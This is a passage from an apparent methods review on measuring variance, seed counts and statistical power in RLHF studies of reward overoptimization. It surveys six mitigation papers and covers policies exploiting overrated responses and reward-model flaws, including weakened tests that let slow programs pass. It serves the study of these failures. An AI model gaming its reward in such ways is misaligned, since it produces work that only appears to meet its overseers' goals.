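The overall scores vary little between runs, with standard deviations of a point or less for models from 3 to 35 billion parameters. A 5-point gain in such an average is unlikely to be due to the seed.

Every run of a given recipe in these studies started from the same model, so the figures leave out variation from earlier stages. An RLHF study would also have to account for variation from the reward model. If the policy stage contributed a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the reward model independently contributed 2, the total would be about 2.2, but repeating only the policy stage would capture only the 0.8.

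Training that changes the weights only slightly may also help keep the spread low. Adam, the optimizer in most of this work, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so the sum of the learning rates over a run gives a crude limit on how far a weight can move. That limit is about 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter programming runs and about 0.012 for the PPO runs of Huang and colleagues. The two setups differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Studies of overoptimization deliberately move policies far from where they started, so a spread measured in runs with little weight change may not apply to them.

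The differences between training runs in *MLToolBench* look too small to use for planning another study. Each score on familiar tasks comes from 250 attempts. If those attempts were independent, evaluation noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, but the three retrained models differed by only 0.6 to 1.0. *MLToolBench* used the same evaluation seeds for every model, and a model may almost always pass some tasks and almost always fail others. Both would reduce the spread, but they may not hold in another experiment.

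The runs by Raoof and colleagues started from the same checkpoint but were not exact repeats. The researchers saved the policies after different amounts of training and used a different learning rate for one run. The spread still helps interpret their main experiment, which compared eight sources of training tasks with one run each. Average scores ranged from 14.1 to 21.7 percent. The best source led the next by 4.3 points, and even the lowest of its three near-copies, at 19.7, beat the runner-up's 17.4. The bottom six sources were all within 2.1 points of each other, about the same as the range among the near-copies, so their order means very little.

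### Training noise and evaluation noise

The spread between retrained models includes evaluation noise as well as real differences between the models. If the two are independent, their variances add:

$$s^2_{\text{between runs}} = \sigma^2_{\text{training}} + \sigma^2_{\text{evaluation}}.$$

When every model answers the same questions, the evaluation term covers only the randomness in how each model answers them, not the randomness in which questions were chosen.

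Whether it is more useful to reduce training noise or evaluation noise depends on their relative size. Suppose training contributes 2 points and evaluation 1, which combine in quadrature to 2.2. Halving the evaluation noise lowers the total only to 2.1. If evaluation contributes 2 points and training 1, halving the evaluation noise lowers the total to 1.4.

The five seeds of Ma and colleagues help to separate the two, because their seven tests range from 125 to 14,267 questions. If retraining changed the answer to each question independently, and no run were better overall than another, the changes would mostly cancel on a long test. The score's standard deviation would be at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the average accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. A larger spread means that many answers improved or worsened together.

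| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Limit if questions varied independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 2.6 points | 4.4 points |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| NQ | 3,610 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2Wiki | 12,576 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

On Bamboogle, question-by-question chance could explain the whole spread. On 2Wiki, whose questions require several searches, the spread was more than three times what such chance could explain, so some runs really were better at these questions than others. The large test reduced the spread on 2Wiki to about 1 point, but adding another 10,000 questions would not have removed the remaining difference between runs.

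Across the same five seeds, SD-Search, the paper's new method, averaged 42.8 percent on the seven tests, and AutoRefine, an older reinforcement learning method, averaged 40.4. Both had standard deviations of 0.8, so the gap is almost five standard errors, and seed variance is unlikely to explain it. A third method, Thinker, averaged 42.9, too close to SD-Search to rank one above the other. Its standard deviation was 0.7, only slightly lower than the others', even though it uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

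Two other studies seem to disagree about whether training or evaluation adds more noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that training noise was about twice as large as the noise from sampling a model's answers. Raoof and colleagues concluded that most of the variation on individual benchmarks was evaluation noise. When they tested their main policy twice, its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. Scores across the three near-copies varied by 1.5 points on a 500-task benchmark and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks.

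Differences in design explain much of the disagreement. Raoof and colleagues started all three runs from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained for fewer than 50 steps, so the runs had little chance to diverge, and their short tests were noisy. The low-resource-language study instead repeated the fine-tuning, which taught the model to reason in Greek. Its runs differed greatly in how often they failed to give a final answer in the requested form. This failure affects many questions at once, so sampling more answers doesn't average it out.

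The evidence for evaluation noise is also weaker than Raoof and colleagues suggest. On the three benchmarks they used during development, their error bars account for a little under half of the variance between the near-copies, though they call the spread between runs slightly larger than the evaluation noise. The rest of the variance may come from the differences in learning rate and training length as well as from chance, and three runs give only a rough estimate of variance.

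### A difference smaller than the spread

Even when training runs differ little, the variation can be larger than the effect being measured. *Why2Speak* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide, at points in a group conversation, whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. One reward counted only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when a correct decision depended on the model's written reasoning. Both rewards are verifiable because the correct decisions are known.

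The researchers scored the policies with macro-F1, which weights the two decisions equally and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.536 before reinforcement learning, 0.520 with the first reward and 0.549 with the second. When the researchers repeated training with other seeds, gaps of this size were within the normal variation between runs, so they treated the three policies as indistinguishable. Someone with only one run of each might have concluded that the bonus helped.

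The test for the 8-billion-parameter model also apparently included only 38 opportunities to speak, since the rate of missed opportunities is a multiple of 1/38 for every version of the model. The first policy missed 15 and the second missed 18, and more seeds would not have made up for so few cases.

The training algorithm may also have kept the effect small. It samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how much better it did than the group's average. If all the responses make the same decision, they get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the correct decision is to speak and the policy does so 1 percent of the time, there is a 92 percent chance that none of the responses in a group of eight will be correct. The policy learns from such a prompt only on the rare occasions when a response is correct, and those occasions differ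 from run to run.

Increasing the usable training signal by an estimated five to ten times didn't raise the score, so the researchers doubt that undertraining was the problem. When a reward change has little effect, as here, the difference between two single runs comes mostly from the seed.

### Why fixing the seed doesn't fix the run

Training runs that use the same seed can still produce different policies, even though the random number generator repeats the same numbers. To choose the next token, which is a word or part of one, the computer divides the range from 0 to 1 into slices as wide as the tokens' probabilities, draws a random number and picks the token whose slice contains it. A rounding difference can move the edge of a slice slightly. If the random number is close enough to that edge, the same seed produces a different token.

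Small numerical differences arise even in routine operations. When Huang and colleagues moved the padding that fills out short inputs from one side to the other, the average score from their largest reward model changed by about 0.0005, which they reasonably call negligible for scoring. But each of their PPO runs sampled a million responses of 53 tokens each. If rounding changed one token choice in ten million, a rerun with the same seed would make about five different choices, and each would affect the updates that follow.

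Reward model training doesn't have this feedback, because the preference pairs stay the same whatever the model learns. That may be why fixing the seed worked so well for the reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and it may not work as well for policies.

The results of large training runs also depend on timing. Raoof and colleagues ran 768 workers in parallel, which kept generating attempts during policy updates, so an attempt could come from a version of the policy up to 16 steps old. A delay on one machine could therefore change which attempts went into an update, and no seed controls network delays. An attempt that took longer than 30 minutes received no reward, so a slow machine could turn a success into a failure. The same could happen in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, where a program close to the time limit might pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

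Using the same seed for the baseline and the fix doesn't remove the random differences between their runs. Both runs may use the prompts in the same order, but once the fix changes an update, the two policies begin to sample different responses. After that, the shared seed has little influence on the comparison.

### When exploitation begins

Chance can also affect when a policy starts to exploit its reward. Suppose each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being a kind that the reward model greatly overrates, and that this chance stays the same until the first such response appears. Among PPO runs of a million responses each, about a quarter would sample such a response within the first 290,000, and about 37 percent would never sample one.

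If the initial chance were one in a thousand, the exploit would appear in nearly every run within the first few thousand responses. Runs should therefore differ most in when exploitation starts if the exploit is rare at first. In practice, one overrated response may not be enough to change the policy, and training can make an exploit more or less likely before it appears. But the example shows how half the runs could collapse while the rest show no problem.

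*Correctness vs Efficiency* studied a common exploit by deliberately weakening the reward, testing programs only on small inputs so that slow programs could pass. It trained six policies with tests of different strictness. The policies behaved almost identically after 400 steps, but by step 3,600, the weaker a policy's tests were, the more slow programs it wrote.

The three seeds of the 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results. On hard problems, 17.3 percent of programs ran out of time or memory after training with weak tests, compared with 8.7 percent after training with the full tests, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.9 points. Exploitation was gradual and affected every run by a similar amount, presumably because the starting model already wrote slow programs fairly often. Such an experiment needs far fewer runs than one where half the policies collapse.

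A long run can also fail late. In the main run of Raoof and colleagues, the average reward stayed close to 0.5, peaked around step 35 and later fell to 0.14. The policy had learned to work on each task for longer, and by the end about 80 percent of its attempts timed out. The same recipe with a different set of tasks improved steadily from 0.54 to 0.73. The researchers argue that the first policy was exploring too much, not cheating. They offer the near-copies as evidence that training before the collapse is repeatable, so the close agreement among them doesn't show whether another run would collapse at the same step, or at all.

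### Steady averages, unsteady behavior

Two policies can have the same average score and fail in different ways. When *Correctness vs Efficiency* trained its 32-billion-parameter model on the full tests, the success rate on the whole benchmark was 61.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On the hard problems, the share of programs that crashed or gave wrong answers was 49.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

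Part of that contrast comes from having only 123 hard problems. But the researchers sampled ten programs per problem, which limits sampling noise to about 1.4 points, so the runs themselves must have differed. Either programs that failed one way in one run failed another way in the next, or changes on easier problems offset changes on the hard ones. The effect of the stricter tests was still clear because they raised this kind of failure by 11.5 points.

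The low-resource-language study had a more extreme case. The runs differed a lot in how often they left out final answers, but a researcher who checked only the language of the reasoning would have thought the recipe perfectly stable.

Reward models show a similar pattern. The accuracy of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on Reddit summaries but 1.3 points on news articles, which were not in the training data. An overoptimizing policy also produces text unlike the training data, so the 0.2-point figure is a poor guide to how consistently the reward models will score that text.

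The small spreads in average accuracy are therefore a poor guide for a study of overoptimization, which measures a particular behavior, often in policies trained close to collapse or past it. Runs have differed most under these conditions. The spread may also differ between the two recipes. If a fix prevents collapse, its runs should all end close together while the baseline's runs remain split. The fix that Banerjee and colleagues tested similarly narrowed the spread. A team therefore has to repeat the baseline as well as the fix, even when the first few runs of the fix agree closely.

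## What counts as an independent run, and how many are needed

Ten runs of an RLHF recipe can count as ten independent tests or barely more than one, depending on which stages the team repeated. If all ten policies learned from the same reward model, they share its flaws, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a new reward model would produce. The number of runs a study needs therefore depends on what changes between runs.

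### Splitting the variance

Suppose a team trains $m$ reward models, trains $r$ policies against each of them, and evaluates each policy $n$ times. The score from evaluation $k$ of policy $j$ trained against reward model $i$ is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the recipe's average over all the reward models and policies it could produce. The term $a_i$ is how much better or worse policies do with reward model $i$, $b_{ij}$ is the effect of chance in policy training, and $e_{ijk}$ is evaluation noise. If these effects are independent and have variances $R$, $P$ and $E$, the variance of the average score is

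$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{R}{m} + \frac{P}{mr} + \frac{E}{mrn}.$$

Extra evaluations shrink only the last term. Extra policy runs shrink the last two, and extra reward models shrink all three. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) derives a similar split for language model scores, with languages in place of reward models.

As an example, suppose the reward model effect has a standard deviation of 2 points and the policy effect 1 point, so that $R = 4$ and $P = 1$, and evaluation noise is negligible. A team that can do ten policy runs could divide them in several ways. The last column of the table compares each design with runs that retrain both the reward model and the policy.

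| Reward models | Policy runs for each | Standard error | Equivalent number of fully independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 points | 1.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 10 |

With one reward model, even a thousand policy runs would estimate $\mu$ only as precisely as 1.25 independent runs. The team could not tell this from its ten scores, which would have a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Dividing that by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard error of 0.32, less than a sixth of the true standard error. A standard 95 percent interval based on the ten scores would contain $\mu$ only about 27 percent of the time.

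The best design also depends on how much compute each stage takes. If training a reward model takes $c_R$ and a policy run takes $c_P$, then for a fixed compute budget the variance is proportional to $(R + P/r)(c_R + r\,c_P)$. In the example, a second policy run per reward model is worthwhile only if a reward model takes more than eight times as much compute as a policy run. Coste and colleagues considered the compute for extra reward models relatively small, so one policy per reward model would usually be better. If policy training contributed most of the variance, with $R = 1$ and $P = 4$, and the two stages took equal compute, two policies per reward model would be best.

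### The unit of replication

Counting related observations as if they were independent is called *pseudoreplication*. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes an extreme case: "You have one experimental unit, observed a million times." It recommends finding the level at which the experiment independently redraws its random conditions, summarizing each unit at that level as one number, and calculating statistics from those numbers.

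With five reward models and two policies for each, averaging the results from each pair of policies gives five observations. The standard deviation of these five averages, divided by $\sqrt{5}$, estimates the right standard error even if $R$, $P$ and $E$ are unknown.

Some recent papers on language models apply this rule to training runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, averages the checkpoints from each seed before comparing seeds, and notes that its 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

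What counts as an independent run depends on the claim. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. They pretrained BERT 25 times because a single copy can support only claims about that copy. Similarly, ten policies trained against one reward model mainly support claims about that reward model.

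A paper can report five seeds without measuring the variation from an earlier stage of the experiment. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies whether a student model picks up a trait from data that a teacher model generated. Its five seeds change the student's initial adapter weights and the order of the data, but all five students learn from the same dataset. The intervals therefore leave out variation between datasets. The paper instead bases its general claims on many traits, tasks and models, which is reasonable because each new trait comes with new data.

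Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap for experiments with several sources of randomness. It resamples the pretrained models and the test examples separately. An RLHF version would draw reward models at random with replacement, keep all the policies trained against each one, draw test prompts the same way, and recompute the gain each time. But if the study has only one reward model, every resample contains that model, so the confidence interval leaves out the variation between reward models.

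### Sharing a reward model between arms

Many fixes change the policy's objective and leave the reward model alone, so the baseline and the fix can use the same reward models. Any effect that a reward model has on both arms then cancels. If the reward model effects in the two arms have the same variance $R$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the measured gain, leaving out evaluation noise, is

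$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gain}) = \frac{2R(1-\rho)}{m} + \frac{2P}{mr}.$$

When each arm has separate reward models, $\rho$ is 0. In the earlier example, five reward models per arm with two policies each would then give a standard error of 1.34 points for the gain. If the arms shared reward models and $\rho$ were 0.8, one reward model with ten policies per arm would give the same standard error. Five shared reward models, each with two policies per arm, would reduce it to 0.72.

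Training the baseline and the fix against the same reward model doesn't cancel the chance differences between policy runs, because the two policies start to diverge soon after the fix changes an update. It also doesn't cancel differences in how much the fix helps with different reward models, which may be most of the variance in overoptimization. Suppose half of all reward models have a flaw that drops the baseline from 50 points to 20, and the fix always keeps the score at 50. The gain is then 30 points with a flawed reward model and 0 with a sound one. Sharing a reward model cancels none of this variation, because the fix's score is constant. A study with one reward model would report either a 30-point gain or no effect, and more policy runs would make that result look more certain without showing how the gain varies between reward models.

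*Memory or a Clock?* shows how a shared condition limits a claim. It tested its two kinds of agent on the same maps, so map difficulty canceled out, but only for claims about those maps. It estimates that measuring the gap between the agents to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for the maps tested but 178 for new maps. Adding maps would be a much better use of the compute than adding 157 seeds.

Pairing can also widen the confidence interval in very small studies. With three unpaired runs per arm, a 95 percent interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, but with three pairs it extends 4.30. Pairing therefore has to cut the standard error by 35 percent to give an equally narrow interval. With ten pairs, it has to cut it by only 7 percent. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), which pretrained small language models in two ways with three seeds each, reports that pairing by seed cut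 the residual spread by about 30 percent. Even with pairing, a difference between the larger models had to reach 8.34 points in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to be significant.

With too few pairs, an exact test also cannot reach significance, whatever the results. The permutation test in *Probe with Participation Trophies* flips the signs of the paired differences in every possible way. Five pairs allow 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. A sixth pair lowers it to about 0.03.

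### Why an ensemble of five counts once

In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, the three policies trained with each cautious rule shared one set of five reward models. Those five models are combined into a single reward, so $m$ is 1 and $r$ is 3 for the ensemble arm.

An ensemble's gain depends on how its members' mistakes overlap, so using the same five reward models separately as the baseline doesn't cancel the effect of which five were used. If the ensemble's result were just the average of its members' results, there would be no gain over that baseline. An ensemble works well when enough members recognize a bad response that the others overrate, and it fails when they all overrate it. One set of five provides one observation of that overlap. If the gain varied between sets with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error would stay above 1.5 points no matter how many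 PPO runs the team added with the same set.

Reusing reward models in new combinations doesn't make the resulting ensembles independent. Ten reward models can form 252 different ensembles of five, but at most two of those ensembles have no members in common.

### The number of runs per arm

Once the unit is settled, a standard calculation gives the number needed. Let $s$ be the standard deviation between independent runs, $D$ the true gain and $N$ the number of runs in each arm. The measured gain has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/N}$. To be significant at the 5 percent level, it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true gain must be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Solving for $N$ gives

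$$N = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{D^2} \approx \frac{15.7\, s^2}{D^2}.$$

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to training with verifiable rewards, where scores varied between seeds by about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per arm, while 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. Verma concludes that most small gains reported from reinforcement learning "would not survive their own variance budget".

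That conclusion depends heavily on $s$. The verifiable-reward policies in the previous section mostly varied by a point or less overall, and with $s = 1$, detecting a 2-point gain takes only about four runs per arm.

| Standard deviation between runs | 3-point gain | 2-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (new policies only, in the example above) | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2.2 points (new reward models and policies) | 9 | 20 | 79 |
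| 5 points (Verma's runs) | 44 | 99 | 393 |

The smallest entries are slightly too low, because the formula treats $s$ as known and a real study must estimate it. For a 2-point gain and $s = 1$, a t-test has about 65 percent power with four runs per arm, 79 percent with five and 88 percent with six. Three runs per arm can reliably detect only gains of about three standard deviations or more.

Much of the disagreement over how many seeds are enough is therefore about $s$. Five runs may be plenty for someone whose policies differ by a point, but someone whose policies differ by 5 points may reasonably want a hundred. In the worked example, a team that retrained only the policy would measure $s$ as 1 point and plan four runs. To support a claim about the whole recipe, it would need 20 runs, each with its own reward model.

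The formula is for planning a study and shouldn't be used to judge a finished one. If $s$ is 5 and ten runs per arm show a gain of 5 points, the result is significant, even though the formula gives 16. The smaller study was more likely to miss the gain, and when power is low, significant results tend to exaggerate the effect.

Reducing $s$ can save more compute than anything else. Verma found that results varied about a third as much between seeds when weights were stored in 4-bit precision instead of the usual 16-bit. Since the number of runs needed depends on $s^2$, one comparison needed about 7 seeds instead of 56. A setup with less variance between seeds helps only if the fix has a similar effect in it, and for overoptimization, the setups with the least variance may be those in which policies barely exploit the reward model.

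### How little three runs reveal about the spread

To use the formula, a team needs an estimate of $s$, and three runs give a very poor one. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of three runs is less than half the true value 22 percent of the time. A team that relied on such a low estimate would plan at most a quarter of the runs it needed. With five runs, the chance of such a large underestimate is still 9 percent. This is why Colas and colleagues recommended a pilot of 20 runs.

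In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the three runs of one recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The paper gives a 95 percent interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true standard deviation. It also calculates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 percent power would take about 11 seeds per arm. The same formula gives 3 seeds per arm at the low end of the interval and about 400 at the high end.

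Pooling runs from different configurations gives a better estimate of run-to-run variance for little extra compute. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested 16 configurations of small language models, training one of them five times and the other 15 twice each. Two runs of the same configuration that differ by $\delta$ give a variance estimate of $\delta^2/2$. One such estimate is nearly useless alone, but combining all 15 with the five repeated runs gives a pooled estimate with 19 degrees of freedom. If the variation between runs is normally distributed, the true standard deviation is probably between 24 percent below and 46 percent above the pooled estimate.

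By repeating runs, the researchers also corrected an earlier estimate of the noise. With one seed per configuration, they had inferred it from the spread of the measured effects, assuming that most changes did nothing. This gave 0.0102, nearly three times the 0.0036 they got from the repeated runs.

A mitigation paper with 12 settings could do the same by running each setting twice, but pooling assumes that the spread is the same in every setting. If the fix narrows the spread by preventing collapse, the pooled estimate is too small for the baseline and too large for the fix.

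### When some runs fail

The runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* don't look normally distributed. Two are almost identical and one is about 8 points lower, which the paper interprets as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation. The formula for $N$ is unreliable for such results because a small study may contain no failures or several.

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained computer vision networks on the scenes that were hardest for the networks, to reduce the worst error a search could find. On a task of estimating surface angles, four of the first five seeds had worst errors between 19 and 28 degrees, but the fifth reached 44. The method's average of 27 degrees was well below the baselines' averages, which ranged from 37 to 51. Yet the method was not significantly better than three of the four baselines, with p-values up to 0.15.

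The study used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the runs. If four of the new method's five runs beat all five baseline runs and the fifth loses to all of them, the p-value is 0.15. One such failure was enough to prevent significance, however large the gains in the other four runs.

Nugent and Deng then estimated the power of their study by simulation. They repeatedly drew scores at random from the existing runs, made the baseline's errors 1.5 times as large as the new method's, and counted how often the test detected the difference. Power was 0.33 with five seeds per method, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen. When they reran the experiment with fifteen seeds, the average error was again 27 degrees, two runs had errors above 40, and every comparison was significant (p ≤ 0.002). The simulation could only reuse the five original scores for each method, which built in a failure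 rate of one run in five. The larger study suggests a slightly lower rate, but the advice to run more seeds was clearly right.

A team may care more about whether a run collapses than about its exact score. It can then compare collapse counts with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the collapses at least this unevenly between runs with and without the fix. Huang and colleagues saw two collapses in four runs with their smallest models. If four runs with a fix had no collapses, the p-value would be 0.43. It would fall to 0.03 if five of ten runs collapsed without the fix and none of ten collapsed with it.

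Comparing scores wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the four baseline runs had win rates of 15, 17, 45 and 47 percent, and four runs with the fix had 46, 47, 48 and 49 percent. The mean gain is 16.5 percentage points, but Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.15 because the baseline runs vary so much.

Power depends strongly on how often the baseline collapses. Suppose the fix always prevents collapse. If half of all baseline runs collapse, 10 runs per arm will produce a significant result 62 percent of the time, and 12 are enough for 80 percent power. If one baseline run in five collapses, 80 percent power takes about 39 runs per arm. If the baseline always collapses, four runs per arm are enough, since four collapses against none gives a p-value of 0.03. A team with few runs should therefore test its fix where the baseline almost always fails, for instance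 with a small reward model and a weak KL penalty. But such a test doesn't show how much the fix helps under milder conditions.

Turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts can also waste information. *Memory or a Clock?* needs 11 seeds to detect a 10-point gap in success rates, but 93 to detect a 10-point gap in the share of runs that "acquired" the task. Most of the variance in that verdict was evaluation noise. Retesting the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Evaluating each agent three times would halve the number of seeds needed. A collapsed policy is usually easier to recognize than an acquired task, but a team still has to choose the threshold before it sees the scores.

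Fisher's test also assumes that runs collapse independently. Suppose the baseline's ten policies came from two reward models, five from each, and one reward model was so flawed that all five of its policies collapsed. The fix's ten policies came from two other reward models, and none collapsed. The p-value is 0.03 if we count policies (five of ten against none of ten), but 1 if we count reward models (one of two against none of two).

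## What the mitigation papers ran and reported

Six studies published from 2023 to 2025 tested fixes for overoptimization. At least four repeated policy training, but few rebuilt the reward model behind the fix, and five used a single task.

The six papers were hand-picked. Five change the reward model or combine several reward models, and none proposes a new constraint on the policy, so the counts can't represent the whole field. The older papers reflect practice when they were published.

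### Four fixes beyond ordinary ensembles

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. combined the scores of separate reward models, which requires running every model on every response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard et al., 2024) avoided this by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. This works only if the models share the same pretraining, because otherwise their weights end up too far apart for the average to be useful.

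In the researchers' simplified model, weight averaging also reduces the influence of features that only some runs learn more than score averaging does. If a fraction $p$ of training runs learns to reward some feature of a summary, averaging the scores of very many reward models gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging the models' weights makes it proportional to $p^2$. A feature that 90 percent of runs learn gets 0.81 instead of 0.9, but one that 20 percent learn gets 0.04 instead of 0.2. An error that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods.

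In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used a kind of ensemble that needs less compute, with three output heads on one network. They trained the network along with the heads and used the lowest of the three scores.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, used only one reward model. Training a new reward head from random weights can damage what the pretrained network already represents. They therefore kept the original head that predicts text and trained both heads together, minimizing

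$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ in their preferred version rewards the network for predicting the responses people chose. The default $\alpha$ was 0.01. They call the result a generalizable reward model, or GRM.

The sixth study, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), uses a different procedure. In each round of iterated RLHF, researchers collect new preferences on the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimize the policy again. The study ran four rounds. The best version kept the preference data from every round and restarted the policy from its original weights each time.

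### Runs, reward models and tasks

In the table, a recipe is one version of the training procedure, and a task is a source of prompts for optimizing the policy or choosing its responses.

| Study | Fix | Reward models trained | Policy runs per recipe | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues (2023) | Cautious ensembles | 5 per setting, forming one ensemble | 3 in the main plot, 1 in others | 1 |
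| Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) | Ensembles with varied pretraining | 25 per task and size | 5 with single reward models | 3 |
| Ramé and colleagues (2024) | Averaged weights | Up to 10, in overlapping sets | Not stated in the main text | 1 |
| Ahmed and colleagues (2024) | Three heads on one network | Not stated whether each seed had a new one | 3 | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues (2024) | Text-prediction loss | No repeats stated for the fix; 3 for the rival ensemble | Not stated | 1 |
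| Wolf and colleagues (2025) | Repeated rounds of RLHF | 4 per seed, one for each round | 8, but 4 for one recipe | 1 |

Four of the six studies trained more than one policy for at least some recipes. Among the studies that trained policies, only Eisenstein and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues clearly built the fix itself more than once with new reward models. Sun and colleagues also did this in their replication, but they trained no policies.

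Even taken together, the studies cover few tasks. Coste et al., Ahmed et al. and Wolf et al. all took instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF, while Ramé et al. and Eisenstein et al. both used summaries of Reddit posts. Wolf et al. also reused Coste et al.'s gold reward model and trained their smaller reward models from a public checkpoint that Coste et al. had released. Both studies found little benefit from averaging reward models under PPO, but a peculiarity of the shared gold model could have affected both results.

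### What they reported about uncertainty

| Study | What the error bars show | Significance test | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Choice of single reward model to compare against | Not stated | Final gold score up to 75% higher |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Spread in accuracy across reward models | Permutation test | 90% wins over the starting policy, against 85.3% for single models |
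| Ramé and colleagues | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the main text | 79.4% wins over a policy trained with the best single model |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Shown only in graphs |
| Yang and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Gold score of 1.5, against 0.5 for an ordinary reward model |
| Wolf and colleagues | Spread across seeds | Not stated | Gold score stays positive where the first round's falls below zero |

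The six papers often give no measure of uncertainty for the main result, and only one reports a significance test. None describes error bars like those of Matrenok and colleagues, which reflect only evaluation noise.

### A study with eight full reruns

For each seed, Wolf and colleagues repeated preference collection, reward model training and policy training through all four rounds. The eight seeds therefore give eight independent results for the whole procedure, apart from the shared starting models, gold model and source of prompts. The models were small, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models.

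With eight runs per recipe, a t-test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between runs. With three runs, the gap would have to be about twice as large. The main finding doesn't depend on detecting such a small gap. After one round, policies that drifted past a KL divergence of about 200 had negative average gold scores, while the fourth-round recipes that restarted the policy stayed positive. Comparing the first and fourth rounds within each seed would be a simple way to confirm this. If all eight seeds improved, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.008.

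The cause of the improvement is less clear. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions, so the best recipe trained its last reward model on four times as much data as its first, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimization. The recipe that used only the newest preferences avoids this confound because its reward model always trained on the same amount of data. It still did better than in the first round, which suggests that fresh data helps even when the amount stays the same, but it was the only recipe run with just four seeds.

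Those four seeds also limit the researchers' conclusion that combining reward models from different rounds didn't help much, because they compared the combinations with the same newest-data recipe. With eight runs against four, even a measured difference of zero would have a 95 percent interval of 1.4 standard deviations in each direction. That range is wide enough to include a useful benefit or some harm from averaging reward models.

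The way they drew the curves makes small gaps harder to judge. They pooled the evaluations from all seeds, sorted them into ranges of KL divergence and averaged the gold scores in each range. If only three runs drift past a KL divergence of 200, the curve beyond that point averages only those three. Comparing one score per seed, such as the gold score at the last step, would avoid this.

Wolf and colleagues also call the spread a standard deviation in the text and a standard error in a caption. With eight runs, the standard deviation is 2.8 times as large as the standard error. If two recipes differ by exactly the length of one error bar, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.07 when the bar is a standard deviation and about 0.49 when it is a standard error.

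The appendix plots every seed separately, which is useful because an average can hide failed runs. In one recipe, each round started from a blend of the previous round's starting policy and its trained policy. The average improved steadily, but some seeds overoptimized so badly that they never recovered. If a quarter of runs fail this way, a study with three seeds has a 42 percent chance of including no failed runs, and a study with eight seeds has a 10 percent chance.

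### A study with one reward model per setting

Yang and colleagues tested GRM with best-of-n sampling and PPO, using 1,000 held-out prompts. In best-of-n with 7-billion-parameter reward models, GRM reached a gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. The limited number of prompts is unlikely to explain that gap. Even if gold scores had a standard deviation of 5 points across prompts, the standard error of the gap would be 0.22.

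The study didn't measure how much the final gold score varies when the reward models are retrained, so it's unclear whether a new pair would give a similar gap. If the standard deviation across retrainings were 0.2 points, the gap would be 3.5 standard errors, but at 0.5 points it would be only 1.4. With a single run per recipe, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about four standard deviations or more, and only if someone has already measured the standard deviation.

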